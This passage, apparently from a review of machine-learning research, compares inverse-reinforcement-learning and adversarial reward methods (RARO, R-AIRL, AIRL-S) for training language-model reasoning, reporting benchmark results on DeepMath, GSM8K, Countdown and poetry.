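| DeepMath | 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry | 1.5B | 0.0 | 2.3 | 7.8 | – |
| Poetry | 3B | 0.0 | 2.3 | 17.2 | – |
| Poetry | 7B | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

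RARO beat supervised training in every comparison, but the supervised model learned to give the expert's answer without reasoning first. DeepMath comes with worked solutions, which Cai and Provilkov withheld from every method because RARO cannot use them. Part of RARO's lead therefore comes simply from letting the model reason before it answers.

A fairer comparison is with a method that also uses reinforcement learning to train the model's reasoning. Its reward depends on the probability the model assigns to the expert's answer after reasoning, so it needs no critic. On DeepMath, this method scored 37.7%, 43.1% and 49.3% at the three model sizes, behind RARO by 3.6, 6.0 and 8.2 points. On Countdown, it scored only 2.2%, possibly because the untrained model's probabilities contained too little information to learn from.

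On DeepMath, RARO scored 7 to 10 points lower than training with a verifier. Both methods had the same reference answers, but the verifier could compare the policy's answer with the reference directly, while RARO's critic had to learn how to judge the two answers. RARO also needed more training steps than the verifier-based method on Countdown, because the critic must learn to tell the answers apart before its judgments are useful.

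The trained critic can rank answers reasonably well. Cai and Provilkov had the 1.5B policy write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, then used the critic to choose between them in a knockout tournament, with four verdicts per match. Accuracy rose from 41.6% for a single answer to 53.6% for the tournament winner. This is more direct evidence about the reward than the critic's success at identifying the expert's answer, because both answers in each match came from the policy.

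Training was less stable on poetry. The policy and critic rewards oscillated, as did the validation score, though it rose overall. Cai and Provilkov compare this to image GANs whose discriminators overfit to temporary quirks of the generator. The critic reads the whole poem, so it can identify the human author by style, which it can't do from a final answer in mathematics. Cai and Provilkov also set $\tau_{\text{crit}}$ to 0.5 for poetry, so an unsure critic gains nothing by declaring a tie instead of guessing. Either difference could contribute to the oscillation, but the experiments do not separate their effects.

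### Token rewards and an undertrained discriminator

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a method called R-AIRL, which uses demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning. Its discriminator gives each token a probability $D$, and the token's reward is the logit $f$. The researchers compared three versions, which train the discriminator at the last token only (sparse), at every fifteenth token (interval) or at every token (dense).

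The researchers expected a discriminator trained to distinguish expert text from policy text to learn differences in style, so they changed what the two classes contain. A policy response is a positive example if its final answer matches the expert's, and a negative example otherwise. The negative class also includes expert solutions with deliberate errors, such as a changed number or a plus sign turned into a minus. Both classes then contain text from both sources, so the source alone no longer determines the label.

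Labeling solutions by agreement with the expert's answer, instead of by source alone, had a large effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With a 3B model and interval rewards, it raised accuracy from 31% to 56%. The probability that a correct solution got a higher reward than an incorrect one rose from 62% to 77%, and adding the corrupted solutions raised it to as much as 85%. But checking agreement is a simple form of verification that works for a number or a multiple-choice letter and would not work for a poem.

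The researchers worry about a discriminator that is too weak. With only one discriminator update for each policy update, they argue, it cannot keep up with the policy, and the reward becomes noisy and easy to exploit. They use three measures against this:

- They store the 50 most recent batches and train the discriminator on a balanced mixture of them.
- They update the discriminator three times for each policy update, after a warm-up of 250 steps.
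- They clip the token rewards.

*TAD*, by contrast, reduced its discriminator's updates. R-AIRL's ablations do not isolate the effects of replay or the extra updates. In the ablations that tested clipping, it made little difference, and accuracy was 58% both with limits of ±5 and with no limit.

Sparse rewards gave the most stable training. On GSM8K, a 7B model reached 85.8% with sparse rewards, 78.8% with interval rewards and 38.4% with dense rewards. The same model reached 70.1% with supervised training and 89.0% when trained with a verifier. Across three models and three datasets, sparse rewards beat supervised training in seven of nine cases, although four of those leads were under 2 points. The comparison leaves out the untrained models, so it is unclear how much either method improved them.

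The researchers attribute the trouble with dense rewards to misjudged tokens, which make the reward noisier. The labels add to the noise because every token of a wrong solution counts as negative, including the correct steps before the first mistake. R-AIRL also averages the token rewards over each response before applying GRPO, so the policy receives only one number for the whole solution, even if the dense reward shows which step went wrong.

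The dense reward's token-level detail is more useful for finding errors. The researchers inserted a single mistake into correct GSM8K solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in the reward. For an 8B model, this drop was within one token of the mistake 65.8% of the time, about 54 percentage points above chance. But the discriminator had been trained on the same kinds of mistakes, so the test may overstate how well it would find others.

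### The model's own correct solutions as the expert

*AIRL-S* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) can work without an outside expert. It samples several solutions to each question from the policy, keeps those with the correct final answer, and trains the discriminator to tell them from the policy's current attempts. The discriminator has the same form as in AIRL, and its logit is used to score each step of a solution.

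This choice of expert avoids the gap between distributions that causes saturation. Suppose the policy solves a question with probability $c$, and the expert samples are its current correct solutions. Let $s$ be a partial solution, and let $v(s)$ be the probability that the policy reaches the right answer from there. Partial solution $s$ occurs $v(s)/c$ times as often among the correct solutions as among all of the policy's attempts, so the ideal logit is

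$$f(s) = \log\frac{v(s)}{c}$$

If $c$ is 0.25, a partial solution from which the policy succeeds half the time has a logit of about 0.69. An error that cuts the chance of success to 5% lowers the logit to about −1.61. The ideal discriminator therefore measures how promising each partial solution is, without labels for individual steps. The logit becomes infinitely negative only when success is impossible, where a very low reward is appropriate.

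The stored solutions come from earlier versions of the policy, and the policy's style may have changed since then. Jin and colleagues regularly remove low-quality stored solutions and add new ones, which should keep the stored solutions similar to the policy's current ones.

Jin and colleagues give the discriminator's reward and an ordinary reward for correct final answers equal weight in the policy's objective. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on 160,000 questions raised its average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and programming from 48.9 to 57.5. The equal mixture did better than either reward alone, so the discriminator seems to provide useful feedback beyond the check on final answers. But the method needs that check even to choose the expert samples, so it does not help with the tasks RARO was designed for.
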